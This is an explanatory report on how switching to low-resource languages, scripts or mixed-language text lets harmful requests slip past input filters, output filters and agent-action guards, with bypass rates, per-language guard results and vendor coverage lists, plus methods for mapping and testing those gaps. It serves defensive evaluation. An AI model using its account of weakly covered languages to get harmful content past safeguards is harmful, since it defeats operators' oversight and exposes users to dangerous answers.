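# How switching languages gets past layered AI safeguards, and how to close the gaps

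## How a guarded model works and where languages fall between its parts

Operators usually surround a public-facing large language model with guards, which are separate classifiers or language models that judge whether a text or an action is safe. An input filter checks the user's request before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks the answer before it reaches the user. The model that writes the answer is called the protected model. It also acts as a check, because its developer has trained it to decline some requests. Each check is a layer, and the layers deployed together make up the stack. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), a technical report on an output filter, states that most production deployments now have guards on both the input and output sides.

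The layers don't necessarily handle the same languages. A model might work in a hundred languages while the filter in front of it works in only twenty. A harmful request in one of the other eighty may then get past a filter that would have stopped it in English.

### One request on its way through the stack

When a user types a question into a company's chat assistant, the input filter reads it first. Many input filters are small language models. *SEALGuard* (Shan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a common design, adapted from Meta's Llama Guard. The software wraps the user's message in a fixed prompt that lists categories of unsafe content, and the first word the guard generates, "safe" or "unsafe", is its verdict. The operator must then decide how to act on that verdict. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), discussing an earlier guard in the same series that reads only requests, mentions allowing,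 blocking, logging, rerouting and escalating the request.

A request that gets through reaches the protected model, which reads it together with the rest of the conversation. The model then writes either an answer or a refusal, without giving a separate verdict on the request. Its choice depends largely on its safety training, in which developers use human judgments of its answers to steer it toward declining harmful requests.

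The output filter reads the model's answer, in some designs alone and in others alongside the request. Chat services show an answer as the model writes it, so a filter that waits for the end may flag harmful text that is already on the screen. Holding back the whole answer avoids this, but the user loses the speed of streaming. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) describes two designs in between. SentGuard holds back roughly a sentence at a time and releases it after a check, while Qwen3Guard-Stream scores the text token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one).

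Some protected models can also use tools, for instance to send a message or make a payment, and a guard may judge the action before it happens. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) point out in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* that such a guard reads the user's request as well as the proposed action. The language of the request can therefore affect the guard's verdict even when the action is the same.

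A harmful answer reaches the user only if every layer lets it through. The bypass rate of the stack is the share of harmful requests for which this happens. Researchers also report bypass rates for single layers tested alone. These can be much higher than the rate for the stack, because a later layer may block a request that one layer misses.

### What a filter gets wrong

Filters err in both directions, so describing one takes two figures. Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it blocks. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a filter for requests and answers, trained on Russian and English. On a Russian test set, the filter had a recall of 88.5% and a false-positive rate of 7.0%. If 100 of 10,000 messages were harmful, a filter with those rates would catch 88 or 89 of them and also flag 693 harmless messages,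 so nearly nine in ten flags would be false alarms.

An operator can usually raise recall by making the filter stricter, but this also produces more false positives. This is partly because words about weapons or fraud appear in journalism, legal analysis and victim support as well as in requests for help with a crime. *HaloGuard 1.0* warns that a guard that relies on such words blocks legitimate users as well as malicious ones.

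The two figures must also come from the same language. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, ran a plain list of offensive words over test cases in eleven languages. On English, the list flagged 52.7% of the harmless cases. On Hindi written in Latin letters, it flagged none of the harmless cases and none of the hateful ones, because it held Hindi words only in their native script. Judged by false positives alone, the list would have seemed to serve this group best.

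### Why the layers cover different languages

A layer's coverage is the set of languages in which someone has shown it to work at a stated level, such as 90% recall with no more than 5% false positives. Most layers produce output in more languages than they cover, and the protected model and the filters acquire their languages in different ways.

The protected model learns most of its languages more or less by accident, from the web text developers train it on. Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Lost in the Tower of Babel*, call this "incidental multilingualism" and say current models have usable competence in over 100 languages. The amount of text varies widely between languages. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of 30 languages, reports that 41.06% of the pages in a 2026 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, were in English, 5.98% in German and 0.84% in Korean.

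A low-resource language is one with little digital text available for training. The number of speakers is a poor guide to how much text there is. In the same snapshot, Spanish, with about 560 million speakers, had a smaller share than German, with 135 million. There is no agreed threshold, but *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) sets it at 0.1% of Common Crawl, which makes Swahili, spoken in much of East Africa, low-resource at 0.0095%.

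Safety training and guards need examples that someone has labelled as harmful or harmless, which are scarcer than unlabelled text. Most of these examples are in English or translated from it. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, reviewed 50 studies and concluded that developers had designed most safety methods for English, around large annotated datasets that do not exist for most languages. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, explain why the shortage is hard to fix. Recruiting native speakers for this sensitive work is slow and costly. Machine translation tends to keep the English references and miss local extremist movements and slurs. Well-trained language models also often refuse to translate harmful prompts, so good safety training makes it harder to produce more safety data.

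The same shortage affects guards. Sabadin and colleagues note that reported coverage is 17 languages for PolyGuard and 119 for Qwen3Guard, but that the multilingual data behind these guards rely substantially on machine translation of English material. Such claims are often unreliable. *TWGuard* (2026), a case study in adapting a guard to one local setting, finds that support for a language does not imply reliability in the context where people use it. In the experiments of *MrGuard* (2025), training a guard on English data alone made it worse at generalising to other languages.

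If other languages appear in the training data mainly as disguises for harmful requests, the guard may develop the opposite fault and treat the language itself as a sign of harm. *HaloGuard 1.0* therefore spreads its 46 languages across both harmful and harmless examples.

A coverage gap is a language in which the protected model can do a task but at least one filter is unreliable. Operators update guards and models separately, so a gap can open when a new protected model knows more languages than the old one, even if the filter has not changed.

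### Where the gaps lie

The language of the request and the language of the reply matter separately, because each filter reads a different text.

| Mismatch | Likely effect on a harmful request | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The input filter does not cover the request language | The request reaches the protected model | The model's own refusals and the output filter |
| The output filter does not cover the reply language | A harmful answer, once written, reaches the user | The input filter and the model's own refusals |
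| Both of the above | Neither filter is reliable | The model's own refusals |
| One message mixes languages | Either filter may misjudge it, even if it covers each language alone | Unknown until someone tests mixed messages |

Shan and colleagues measured the mismatch at the input. Llama Guard stopped 59% of unsafe prompts in English and 50% across a set that included nine Southeast Asian languages. OpenAI's moderation tool stopped 60% in English and 29% across the set. Since both tools missed about two in five unsafe prompts even in English, coverage is a matter of degree, and an operator has to state what detection rate counts as reliable before calling any language covered.

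On the output side, *OpenGuardrails* (2025) compares guards that judge answers, using the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. WildGuard, an open guard, scored 74.5 in English and 44.4 in its weakest listed language. The scores of each Qwen3Guard model stayed within about three points across all the listed languages. At least on this test, output filters can perform fairly evenly across languages, so an operator has to check each filter individually.

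A model's reply may be in a different language from the question, either because the user asked for a translation or because the model switched unprompted. Based on benchmark scores of 96 to 98% for replying in the right language, Mukherjee and colleagues calculate that a service with more than 2 billion queries a day would reply in the wrong language to over 40 million of them. That figure is extrapolated from a benchmark, not counted from logs, but even a much smaller number would matter to an operator whose output filter covers only the expected languages.

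Using the same guard to check both input and output does not help much here. If it cannot process a language in the input, it probably cannot process it in the output either, so an exchange entirely in that language falls into the third row of the table.

The last row concerns code-switching, which means using two or more languages in one message. Sabadin and colleagues observe that resources made for individual languages don't cover such text, and that most safety evaluations leave it out. Good results in Hindi and in English are therefore weak evidence of how a model will handle a message that contains both.

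### Why the protected model has to understand the request

A gap in a filter does little harm if the protected model cannot understand the request well enough to act on it and write a usable answer. A low rate of harmful answers can simply reflect this inability. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports on two models that take both images and text. In several low-resource languages, they gave few harmful answers but also few refusals. Mostly, they had misread the request. The paper calls this "robustness-by-failure". It is unreliable protection, because harmful answers became more frequent where the models followed the instruction better.

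An evaluation therefore has to distinguish refusal from incomprehension. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) does this for models that use tools, by separately labelling replies in which the model states that it cannot recognise or read the language. The worrying case is a model that understands a request and does not refuse it. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports this pattern. It measured the probability that a model would produce a standard refusal phrase, in English or in the language of the request. For low-resource languages, that probability was close to zero even where the model appeared to have understood. The measure misses refusals in other languages, so the true refusal rate may be somewhat higher.

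In the best-known demonstration, *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated 520 harmful English requests to test whether they would bypass GPT-4's safeguards. Under 1% succeeded in English, but 79% succeeded in at least one of four low-resource languages. The study tested only the GPT-4 of that time, with no separate filter. Poor comprehension still limited the attack, since about two-thirds of the replies in two of the four languages were unclear, often because the model had merely identified the language or translated the request back into English.

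Later studies found that the effect of translation varies by model. Marx and Dunaiski found plain translation mostly ineffective against newer commercial models. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), two leading models scored the same in English as across four languages. Neuwinger and colleagues tested open models in 60 languages and found that some had near-zero failure rates throughout, others did clearly worse after translation, and one failed most often in English.

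### Evaders and ordinary speakers

Someone who wants a harmful answer and expects a refusal in English can switch languages to avoid it. They don't need to speak the other language, because they can use a translation service, and they can try several languages. The same gap can also affect ordinary speakers, who get weaker protection unintentionally when they write in the language they use every day.

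The combined bypass rate of 79% from 2023 applies to an evader who can choose among four languages. For someone who writes in only one of them, the rate was between 16% and 53%, depending on the language.

Ordinary speakers may be put in danger without asking for anything harmful or trying to get past a safeguard. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a model that, when answering in Hausa, presented toxic local products as safe for people. The same speakers may also have harmless messages blocked. Lemofouet and colleagues add that code-switching is a normal way to communicate in many African settings, so a filter that treats mixed language as a sign of evasion would penalise people for how they usually talk. Sabadin and colleagues say that if an operator makes a filter more sensitive for a low-resource language without data to tell harm from everyday speech, the filter silences more of the people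 it should protect.

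## Finding out which languages each layer covers

To find coverage gaps before an evader does, an operator can draw up a coverage map, a table with a row for each language and a column for each layer. The operator marks a cell "documented" if the maker lists the language for that product, or "tested" if someone has measured the layer in that language, along with the result, good or bad. Every other cell is "unknown". Most maps start out with mostly "unknown" cells, which shows the operator how much protection they had assumed without evidence.

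### Drawing up the map

The rows should include the languages in the service's traffic, those of the countries where it operates, and those on any filter's list. They should also include every language the protected model can handle, because someone evading the safeguards may write in one that no ordinary customer uses. A language needs separate rows for different scripts and for regional varieties that give common words different meanings. Frequent mixtures, such as Hindi with English, also need their own rows.

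A layer often needs more than one column. The protected model needs separate columns for understanding requests and for writing answers, because a model may do one much better than the other. Mukherjee and colleagues give the example of a model that is strong in Spanish and Portuguese. It might follow an instruction in Mirandese, a related minority language of Portugal, but write Mirandese poorly. The model also needs a column for how reliably it refuses harmful requests, which is unknown until someone tests it with such requests. A guard service that bundles several filters needs a column for each, since their lists of supported languages can differ.

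The operator then fills in the cells, starting with the cheapest evidence:

1. Copy the documented languages from the maker's page for the exact product, version and settings in use, and note the date.
2. Measure the model's ability with harmless tasks that have checkable answers, in as many languages as possible.
3. Test the filters, first in the languages where the model proved able. Record the recall, the false-positive rate, the number of test items, the version and the date.
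4. Leave everything else as unknown, and treat an unknown filter as unreliable wherever the model is able.

The third step costs the most, because labelled examples are scarce, so the results of the second step decide where to spend the money.

### Why the model's own list is not enough

An operator could fill in the model's columns by asking the model which languages it supports. Mukherjee and colleagues tested how far an operator could trust the answer. They had no official list to compare it with because, they say, no major provider publishes a complete one.

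They asked five leading models for a list of supported languages with their codes, using 20 English wordings. Some wordings were plain and others added a scenario, such as a procurement check. The model then had to write a sentence in every language it had listed. GlotLID, a program that estimates which language a text is in, checked whether each sentence matched the listed language.

| Model | Languages listed in all 20 answers | Languages listed at least once | Of those, confirmed by GlotLID |
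|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 187 | 134 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38 | 187 | 140 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 | 183 | 134 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 7 | 41 | 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 9 | 18 | 17 |

The languages a model listed depended heavily on how the question was worded. Llama 4 Maverick named 183 different languages across twenty answers, but only English appeared in all of them. The GlotLID check then removed about a quarter of the languages on each of the three longest lists.

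Asking models directly whether they could write or speak a language worked better for some than for others. The researchers asked each model about every language for which it had passed the check. GPT-5.4 said yes for 99.5% of its languages. Llama 4 Maverick said yes for only 64%, although it had written a recognisable sentence in every language it was asked about. When the researchers instead showed the five models a sentence and asked for its language code, the models got between 56% and 74% right.

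The second half of the study tested what the models could do in 203 languages, using machine-translated prompts for every language except English. The models wrote short stories, held practice conversations with a language learner, translated to and from English, and wrote Python code from a description. They also wrote longer texts in 141 of the languages.

The models could decline any task they could not do reliably, but they seldom did. On the shorter tasks, they typically refused less than 6% of requests, and often less than 2%. Many of their answers were poor. The share of programs that passed the benchmark's tests ranged from 59.4% for Qwen 3.5 to 85.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The best score for translation out of English was GPT-5.4's 35.44 on chrF++, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100.

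An operator therefore can't expect the model to decline a request just because it is weak in that language, or take a willing reply as a sign of competence. All the tasks were harmless, so the figures don't show how readily these models would give harmful answers in the same languages.

A short list also didn't reliably mean that a model could use few languages. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite listed only 18 languages across all its answers, but in the long writing task it kept to the requested language 89.3% of the time in the group with the fewest resources, the best result of the five models.

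Akan, a language of Ghana, was missing from the confirmed lists of both Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, but when given an instruction and a sentence in Akan, both models translated the sentence correctly into English. Qwen 3.5 answered that it could not write or speak Asturian, a language of northern Spain, and then translated an Asturian sentence correctly. Asturian was also missing from Gemini's confirmed list, but Gemini identified the language from a sample.

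These are single short sentences, and some of the study's contradictions are weaker than they look. A language may be missing from a confirmed list because GlotLID failed to recognise it or labelled it as a different dialect, even though the model named it. Albanian's absence from Claude Opus 4.6's confirmed list of 140 languages looks like an error of this kind. In the study's own test on text in known languages, GlotLID gave the exact expected code for 81.4% of samples. In another case, GPT-5.4 denied knowing Tagalog, but the question had called the language "Q34057", a catalogue code. Even so, a language's absence from a model's list is not evidence that the model can't follow a request in it.

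An operator can run a smaller version of the behavioural test. Asking 20 short questions with known answers in each of 200 languages takes 4,000 requests, which is a small job for most services. The score should count only correct answers, since fluency or willingness to answer is weak evidence of coverage.

If the questions are machine translations, a low score may partly reflect poor translation. In the study, an automatic quality estimate for the translated prompts averaged 0.488 in the group of languages with the fewest resources and 0.821 in the best group. Mukherjee and colleagues found that prompt quality explained only part of the models' poor results, but a speaker of the language should still check a sample of the questions before the operator records that a model can't handle that language.

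### What guard makers document

Guards usually come with language lists, but makers mean different things by "supported". Three large cloud companies sell guards as services:

- Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers Bedrock Guardrails. Its languages are in AWS's *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, here as it stood in June 2026.
- Microsoft offers Azure AI Content Safety, which includes Prompt Shields, a detector of attempts to override a model's instructions. The details here come from Microsoft's *Language support* as of April 2026.
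- Google offers Model Armor, and an entry of 8 June 2025 in Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* gives its tested languages.

| Service | Languages with the strongest claim | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Bedrock Guardrails content filters, Classic tier | English, French and Spanish, tuned and tested | AWS calls its guardrails "ineffective" in unsupported languages |
| Bedrock Guardrails content filters, Standard tier | 17 languages, tuned and tested | 67 further entries, tested but not tuned; the same warning for the rest |
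| Azure AI Content Safety, including Prompt Shields | Chinese, English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Portuguese and Spanish, trained and tested | A longer list marked "supported"; quality might vary, so customers should test |
| Model Armor's content and attack filters | Chinese (Mandarin), English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish, tested | The filters can work in others, but quality might vary |

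The map should mark unlisted languages as a known gap for AWS, given its warning. It should mark them as unknown for Microsoft and Google, whose wording is softer.

With Amazon's service, the tier setting determines which languages the filters cover. According to AWS's *Tailor responsible AI with new safeguard tiers in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), the Classic tier is the default. An operator who has read about the Standard tier's wide coverage but never changed the setting has filters for only three languages. The Standard tier relies on cross-region inference, which can send requests to data centres in other regions, so an organisation with strict rules on data location may hesitate to switch.

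Bedrock's language coverage depends on the filter as well as the tier, so a single column headed "Bedrock" would hide the differences. Its word filters, which block listed words, and its contextual grounding checks, which compare an answer with source material, cover only English, French and Spanish in either tier. In the Standard tier, the list of supported languages has 100 entries for the filter that blocks topics the operator has banned, and 84 for the content filters.

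The lists also change quickly. AWS added French and Spanish to Bedrock Guardrails only in December 2024 (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports additional languages*, 2024). In June 2025 it added the Standard tier, which supports up to 60 languages according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025).

Microsoft advertises support for more than 100 languages on its product page, *Azure AI Content Safety*. In its launch post, however, Microsoft said it had trained the text model on more than 100 languages and designed it to support eight, the same eight as in the table. An operator who copies the larger number into the map will mark dozens of languages as documented when, according to that post, the model was only trained on them. Three features work only in English: the checks for protected material, the checks on whether an answer matches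 its sources, and the standard version of custom categories.

Model Armor's language coverage depends partly on how an application calls it. Google Cloud's *MultiLanguageDetectionMetadata* describes multi-language detection as an optional setting. When it is on, Model Armor detects the language unless the application states one, in which case it uses only the stated language. If a developer hard-codes English, Model Armor could therefore judge every message as English, whatever its actual language. Until 27 February 2026, Model Armor instead skipped any request whose stated and detected languages differed.

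The list of nine tested languages dates from June 2025. Google has since replaced the filter, releasing version 3 in May 2026 and version 4 in September. Neither version's release notes mention languages, so an operator can't assume that test results for the old filter apply to the new one.

Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard are open models that operators can run themselves. *TWGuard* reports that Llama Guard supports eight languages and notes that the model card for the version it tested does not list Mandarin. Sabadin and colleagues cite 119 languages for Qwen3Guard. Both counts are second-hand, so an operator should check them against the model card for the exact version. A guard may still work in unlisted languages because it can inherit some ability from the general model it is built on, but *TWGuard* cautions that reliability there is hard to guarantee.

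Neither AWS's list nor Google's release notes give a detection rate for any language, so a cell marked "documented" doesn't establish that the layer covers that language. Mukherjee and colleagues want model providers to publish versioned language lists with quality and safety results for each language. The same format would work for guards.

### Regional varieties and scripts

*TWGuard* warns, based on a case study of Taiwan, that a guard may fail in local use even when it lists the language as supported. In Taiwan, *xífù* commonly means "daughter-in-law", but elsewhere in the Mandarin-speaking world it often means "wife". What counts as harmful also varies by place, and *TWGuard* suggests that a prompt about same-sex marriage might need different labels in Taiwan and Singapore. A guard trained on "Chinese" as a single language cannot reliably determine which interpretation applies.

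The researchers tested several guards on 665 messages derived from Taiwanese chatbot conversations and forum posts, a fifth of them harmful. Qwen3Guard's training data included roughly 107,000 Mandarin prompts, so its developers had clearly prepared for the language. Yet in its stricter setting, the guard wrongly flagged 21 harmless messages, 18 of them on political topics. One was a request for a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's president, which local annotators regarded as ordinary civic discussion.

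Llama Guard 3 made the opposite error and missed 58 of the 133 harmful messages. About 69% of the misses were rhetorical questions, which are common on Taiwanese internet forums. Others used local slang or words from Hokkien, another language spoken in Taiwan, written with Chinese characters chosen for their sound. Mandarin isn't one of Llama Guard 3's officially supported languages, so its misses are less surprising than Qwen3Guard's false alarms.

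Further training on 16,267 local examples raised the same guard's recall from 56.4% to 94.0%, so a lack of local examples probably caused much of the problem. But the test messages came from the same pool as the training data, so the gain on other Taiwanese text could be smaller.

Taiwanese Mandarin should have its own row on the map, and local reviewers should decide what counts as harmful in Taiwan. *TWGuard* names Spanish, German and Hindustani as languages with similar regional differences.

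A guard may also fail to recognize a familiar word in an unfamiliar script, because it learns from sequences of characters. The offensive-word list that caught nothing in Hindi written in Latin letters was an extreme case. A trained guard may do better, but an operator can't infer that from its results in the usual script.

AWS's list has separate entries for some scripts of the same language, such as Cyrillic and Latin for Serbian. Simplified Chinese is listed as tuned, while Traditional Chinese, the form used in Taiwan, is listed as tested but not tuned. A single row labelled "Chinese" would wrongly show both as tuned.

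The table can't include a row for every dialect. It is reasonable to split a language into separate rows where a maker's language list does so, where the service's traffic contains both forms, or where local reviewers report that the guard misreads common expressions.

### Ranking the gaps on a worked example

A map may show dozens of gaps, and the operator has to decide which to deal with first. A gap is more serious when the model is more capable in the language and the weaker filter misses more, so one simple way to score gaps is to multiply the model's ability by that filter's miss rate.

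Suppose an operator maps five invented languages. Model ability is the share of harmless test tasks that the model completes correctly. Guard weakness is the miss rate (1 minus recall) of the weaker filter, because one unreliable filter is enough to create a coverage gap. If a filter's coverage of a language is unknown, the operator assigns it a miss rate of 1. If the coverage is documented but untested, the operator uses 0.5 as a placeholder.

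| Language | Model ability | Input filter | Output filter | Guard weakness | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | Tested, recall 0.92 | Tested, recall 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.90 | Documented | Tested, recall 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.80 | Tested, recall 0.60 | Unknown | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| D | 0.30 | Unknown | Unknown | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| E | 0.85 | Tested, recall 0.88 | Tested, recall 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

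Language C has the highest priority, followed by E, B, D and A. C leads partly because nobody has tested its output filter. If a test found a recall of 0.60 or better, C's priority would drop to 0.32. E's score is based entirely on measurements, so more testing is unlikely to help, and the operator should start improving the output filter.

B's rank depends on the placeholder. If the operator counted its documented filter as unknown, B would score 0.90 and rank first. If a test showed that the filter missed only 20% of harmful requests, B would score 0.18. The filter is therefore worth testing early, even though B ranks third.

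Language D has the least coverage but ranks fourth, because the model fails seven in ten tasks in that language. If the next model's ability in D were 0.85, D would overtake C even with the same filters, so the operator has to measure ability again whenever the model changes.

The score is only for deciding which languages to work on first. It isn't a bypass rate, because it leaves out the stronger filter and the model's own refusals. It also leaves out how many people use each language. That makes sense for evaders, who can switch to a language few people use, but when two languages have similar scores, the operator should start with the one more people use. The score doesn't count false positives either, so a low-priority language may still have a filter that blocks too many harmless messages.

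## Testing whether a guard's verdict changes with the language

An operator filling in a coverage map has to compare results across languages, which is hard to do with ordinary test sets. If a guard catches 90% of the harmful requests in an English set and 80% in a Turkish set, the guard may be weaker in Turkish, or the Turkish requests may be harder to catch. A paired test avoids this problem. The tester translates items already labelled harmful or harmless, runs the guard on both versions and compares the verdicts. Because the content and label stay the same, a changed verdict can come only from the language, a quirk of the translation or randomness in the guard. The method works equally well for a change of script or for messages that mix languages.

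An item's label must still be correct after translation. A translator may soften a threat, and the guard would then be right to change its verdict. Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) checked for this in *PolyGuard*, the paper behind the 17-language guard of that name. Three readers labelled the English and translated versions of 50 items in each of 16 languages. The majority labels for the two versions agreed closely, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Japanese was lowest, at 0.76. The readers agreed much less with one another, at 0.46, so what counts as harmful was partly a matter of opinion.

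### The measures, worked through on one guard

Suppose an operator has 200 harmful and 800 harmless requests, each written in English and in an invented language P, and runs the same guard on both versions of each request.

| Requests | Blocked in both | Blocked only in English | Blocked only in P | Passed in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 harmful | 150 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| 800 harmless | 24 | 16 | 32 | 728 |

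The two middle columns hold the flips, which are the pairs with different verdicts. The operator also tests a trivial change, called a placebo, by altering only the spacing in the English requests, and 18 of the 1,000 verdicts flip.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | Pairs with different verdicts ÷ all pairs | (30 + 10 + 16 + 32) ÷ 1,000 = 8.8% |
| Placebo-adjusted flip rate | Flip rate after translation − flip rate after the placebo | 8.8 − 1.8 = 7.0 points |
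| Change in recall | Recall in P − recall in English | 160/200 − 180/200 = −10 points |
| Change in false-positive rate | False-positive rate in P − false-positive rate in English | 56/800 − 40/800 = +2 points |

The flip rate doesn't use the labels, so it measures how unstable the guard is, not whether it got worse. Some studies instead report the share of pairs on which the verdicts agree, which *MrGuard* calls cross-lingual consistency. Here it would be 91.2%.

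Flips in opposite directions cancel out in the error rates. Among the harmful requests, 40 verdicts flipped, but the guard caught only 20 fewer requests. Flips can cancel out almost completely. *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) had Gemma 4, a general language model, sort the same requests into four safety levels, first in Bangla and then in Bangla mixed with another language. Its accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points, but 3.6% of its answers went from right to wrong and 3.4% from wrong to right.

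McNemar's test, which Kabir and colleagues also use, checks whether flips in one direction outnumber flips in the other by more than chance would explain. With b flips one way and c the other, the statistic is (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. For the harmful requests in the example, it is (20 − 1)² ÷ 40, or about 9.0. If the operator had tested only 40 harmful requests and found flips in the same proportion (6 against 2), the statistic would be 1.1, so the same ten-point drop in recall could be chance.

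### Separating language from noise and wording

Guards built on language models can give different verdicts on practically the same text. LinguaGuardBench, a benchmark released in October 2026 by Demirkiran and Ernstberger of the security firm Kontext, measured this noise with a placebo that added a space at the end of the user's request and removed doubled spaces. One open model, gpt-oss-120b, changed 12.7% of its verdicts after the placebo. Another, GLM 5.2, changed 6.6% after a translation into German and 6.1% after the placebo, so noise could explain most of the apparent language effect.

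Repeated runs also help a tester tell whether a verdict changed because of the language or would have changed anyway. Demirkiran and Ernstberger ran each cloud-hosted guard three times on every item, at the setting meant to make its output most repeatable. Subtracting the placebo rate corrects the average, but it doesn't identify which individual flips were noise.

A translation changes a request's phrasing as well as its language, and some guards are sensitive to phrasing. The study therefore included six English rewordings of every request: one with typing errors, one written by a person, and four written by a language model in styles such as terse, or wordy and polite. If a guard changes its verdict as often on these as on translations, more training data in other languages may not help, because the weakness is sensitivity to phrasing.

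Mostly, the guards did not. Averaged over the six rewordings, no general-purpose model exceeded its placebo rate by more than 1.4 points. ShieldAgent, a guard built to judge the behaviour of agents, exceeded its own by 3.5 points on rewordings and by 7.7 on translations, so wording might account for almost half of its instability. Style could also shift the error rates of small models. Polite, wordy requests lowered the false-positive rate of Nemotron 3 Nano 4B by 4.8 points and raised that of Qwen 3.5 9B by 3.0. (The number before the B gives a model's size in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training.)

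### When only the user's request changes language

LinguaGuardBench tests guards that judge an agent's next action. It reuses 1,220 steps from an existing English benchmark, 352 labelled unsafe and 868 safe, in which agents do banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. Each step contains the user's request, a history of the agent's notes and tool results, and the action the agent proposes. Demirkiran and Ernstberger translated the request into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic (a major language of Ethiopia), keeping file names, dates and amounts unchanged. They left the rest of each step byte-for-byte identical.

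They collected verdicts from 19 guards, ranging from leading commercial models to small open ones. Four were built specifically to judge agents. One was a control, a copy of Gemini 3.8 Flash that never received the user's request.

Among the nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the average placebo-adjusted flip rate was 1.5 points in French, 2.1 in German, 3.1 in Turkish, 4.2 in Swahili and 4.4 in Amharic. The four purpose-built guards, all in this group, averaged 2.5 points in French and 6.2 in Amharic, compared with 0.7 and 3.0 for the five general models. Nemotron 3 Nano 4B accounted for nearly half of the general models' Amharic figure, so a typical small general model flipped less often than the average suggests.

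The table gives eight of the guards. The last two columns hold the largest change in any tested language, in whichever direction it went.

| Guard | Recall in English | False-positive rate in English | Largest change in recall (points) | Largest change in false-positive rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.7% | 1.2% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.8% | 7.2% | −0.4 | +0.5 |
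| GLM 5.2 | 99.7% | 31.3% | −0.1 | −1.1 |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 97.7% | 33.8% | +1.7 | +5.0 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 100% | 30.3% | 0.0 | +2.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 86.4% | 26.2% | −3.1 | +2.5 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 54.0% | 17.2% | −7.4 | −1.4 |
| ShieldAgent 7B | 91.8% | 43.8% | +2.3 | −7.6 |

Every statistically significant loss of recall occurred in a guard with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The largest was in Nemotron Nano 9B, which missed about 26 more of the 352 unsafe steps when the request was in Amharic than when it was in English. It already missed nearly half of the steps in English, so the switch to Amharic added relatively few misses.

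Open guards of 12 to 30 billion parameters mostly erred the other way, blocking more safe steps. The largest increase for Nemotron 3.5 30B was about 43 more blocked steps out of 868. Size only roughly predicts the direction of error, though. Qwen 3.8 27B barely changed, and TS-Guard, a purpose-built guard with 7.6 billion parameters, also blocked more safe steps in three of the five languages.

ShieldAgent's results show why an operator needs the error rates as well as the flip rate. It changed 12.1% of its verdicts when the request was in Swahili, the highest rate for any guard after translation. But its false-positive rate fell by 5.3 points and its recall by only 0.6, so most of those changes were corrections. They are still a problem, because a guard whose strictness depends on the user's language is hard to set correctly for anyone.

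The flip rate also depends on the score at which a step counts as blocked. Most of the guards gave each step a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, and Demirkiran and Ernstberger counted a step as blocked at 0.5 or above in their main results. When they counted only a score of 1, the average adjusted flip rate of Nemotron 3.5 30B after translation rose from 2.2 to 5.7 points. A paired test therefore has to use the threshold the operator has deployed.

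### Why the strongest guards barely moved

The leading commercial guards changed by about one point at most. In the control, a copy of Gemini 3.8 Flash that never received the request gave the same verdict as the full version in all 3,660 comparisons on the original English. The agent's notes and proposed action were evidently enough to determine this guard's verdict, so translating the request could make no difference.

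A guard that can solve the benchmark without the user's request is well protected against a change of language, but the benchmark then doesn't test whether the guard understands requests. A guard needs that ability to judge actions that are safe only if the user asked for them, such as a large payment to a new account.

The weaker guards may have reacted to a mismatch between the language of the request and that of the history. In about 60% of the steps, the history repeated most of the original English request, so after translation the guard received, for example, a Turkish request followed by an English account of it. TS-Guard's adjusted flip rate was 4.1 points on those steps and 2.4 on the rest. Nemotron 3.5 30B showed the reverse pattern, at 1.8 and 2.8. Demirkiran and Ernstberger take this as a sign that it treated the foreign-language request itself as suspicious. They proposed both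 explanations after seeing the results. If the mismatch is part of the cause, flip rates might be lower in a live service, where an agent that receives a Turkish request may also write its notes in Turkish.

The Swahili and Amharic results need the most caution, because nobody on the team reads either language. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the translations, and two language models checked them against the English, one by translating them back. These checks led to repairs in four Amharic requests, including one in which "both lunch and dinner" had become "lunch or dinner". Any translation errors that the models missed would be counted as effects of the language. Amharic was also the only language not written in the Latin alphabet, so the study can't separate the effect of script from that of scarce training data.

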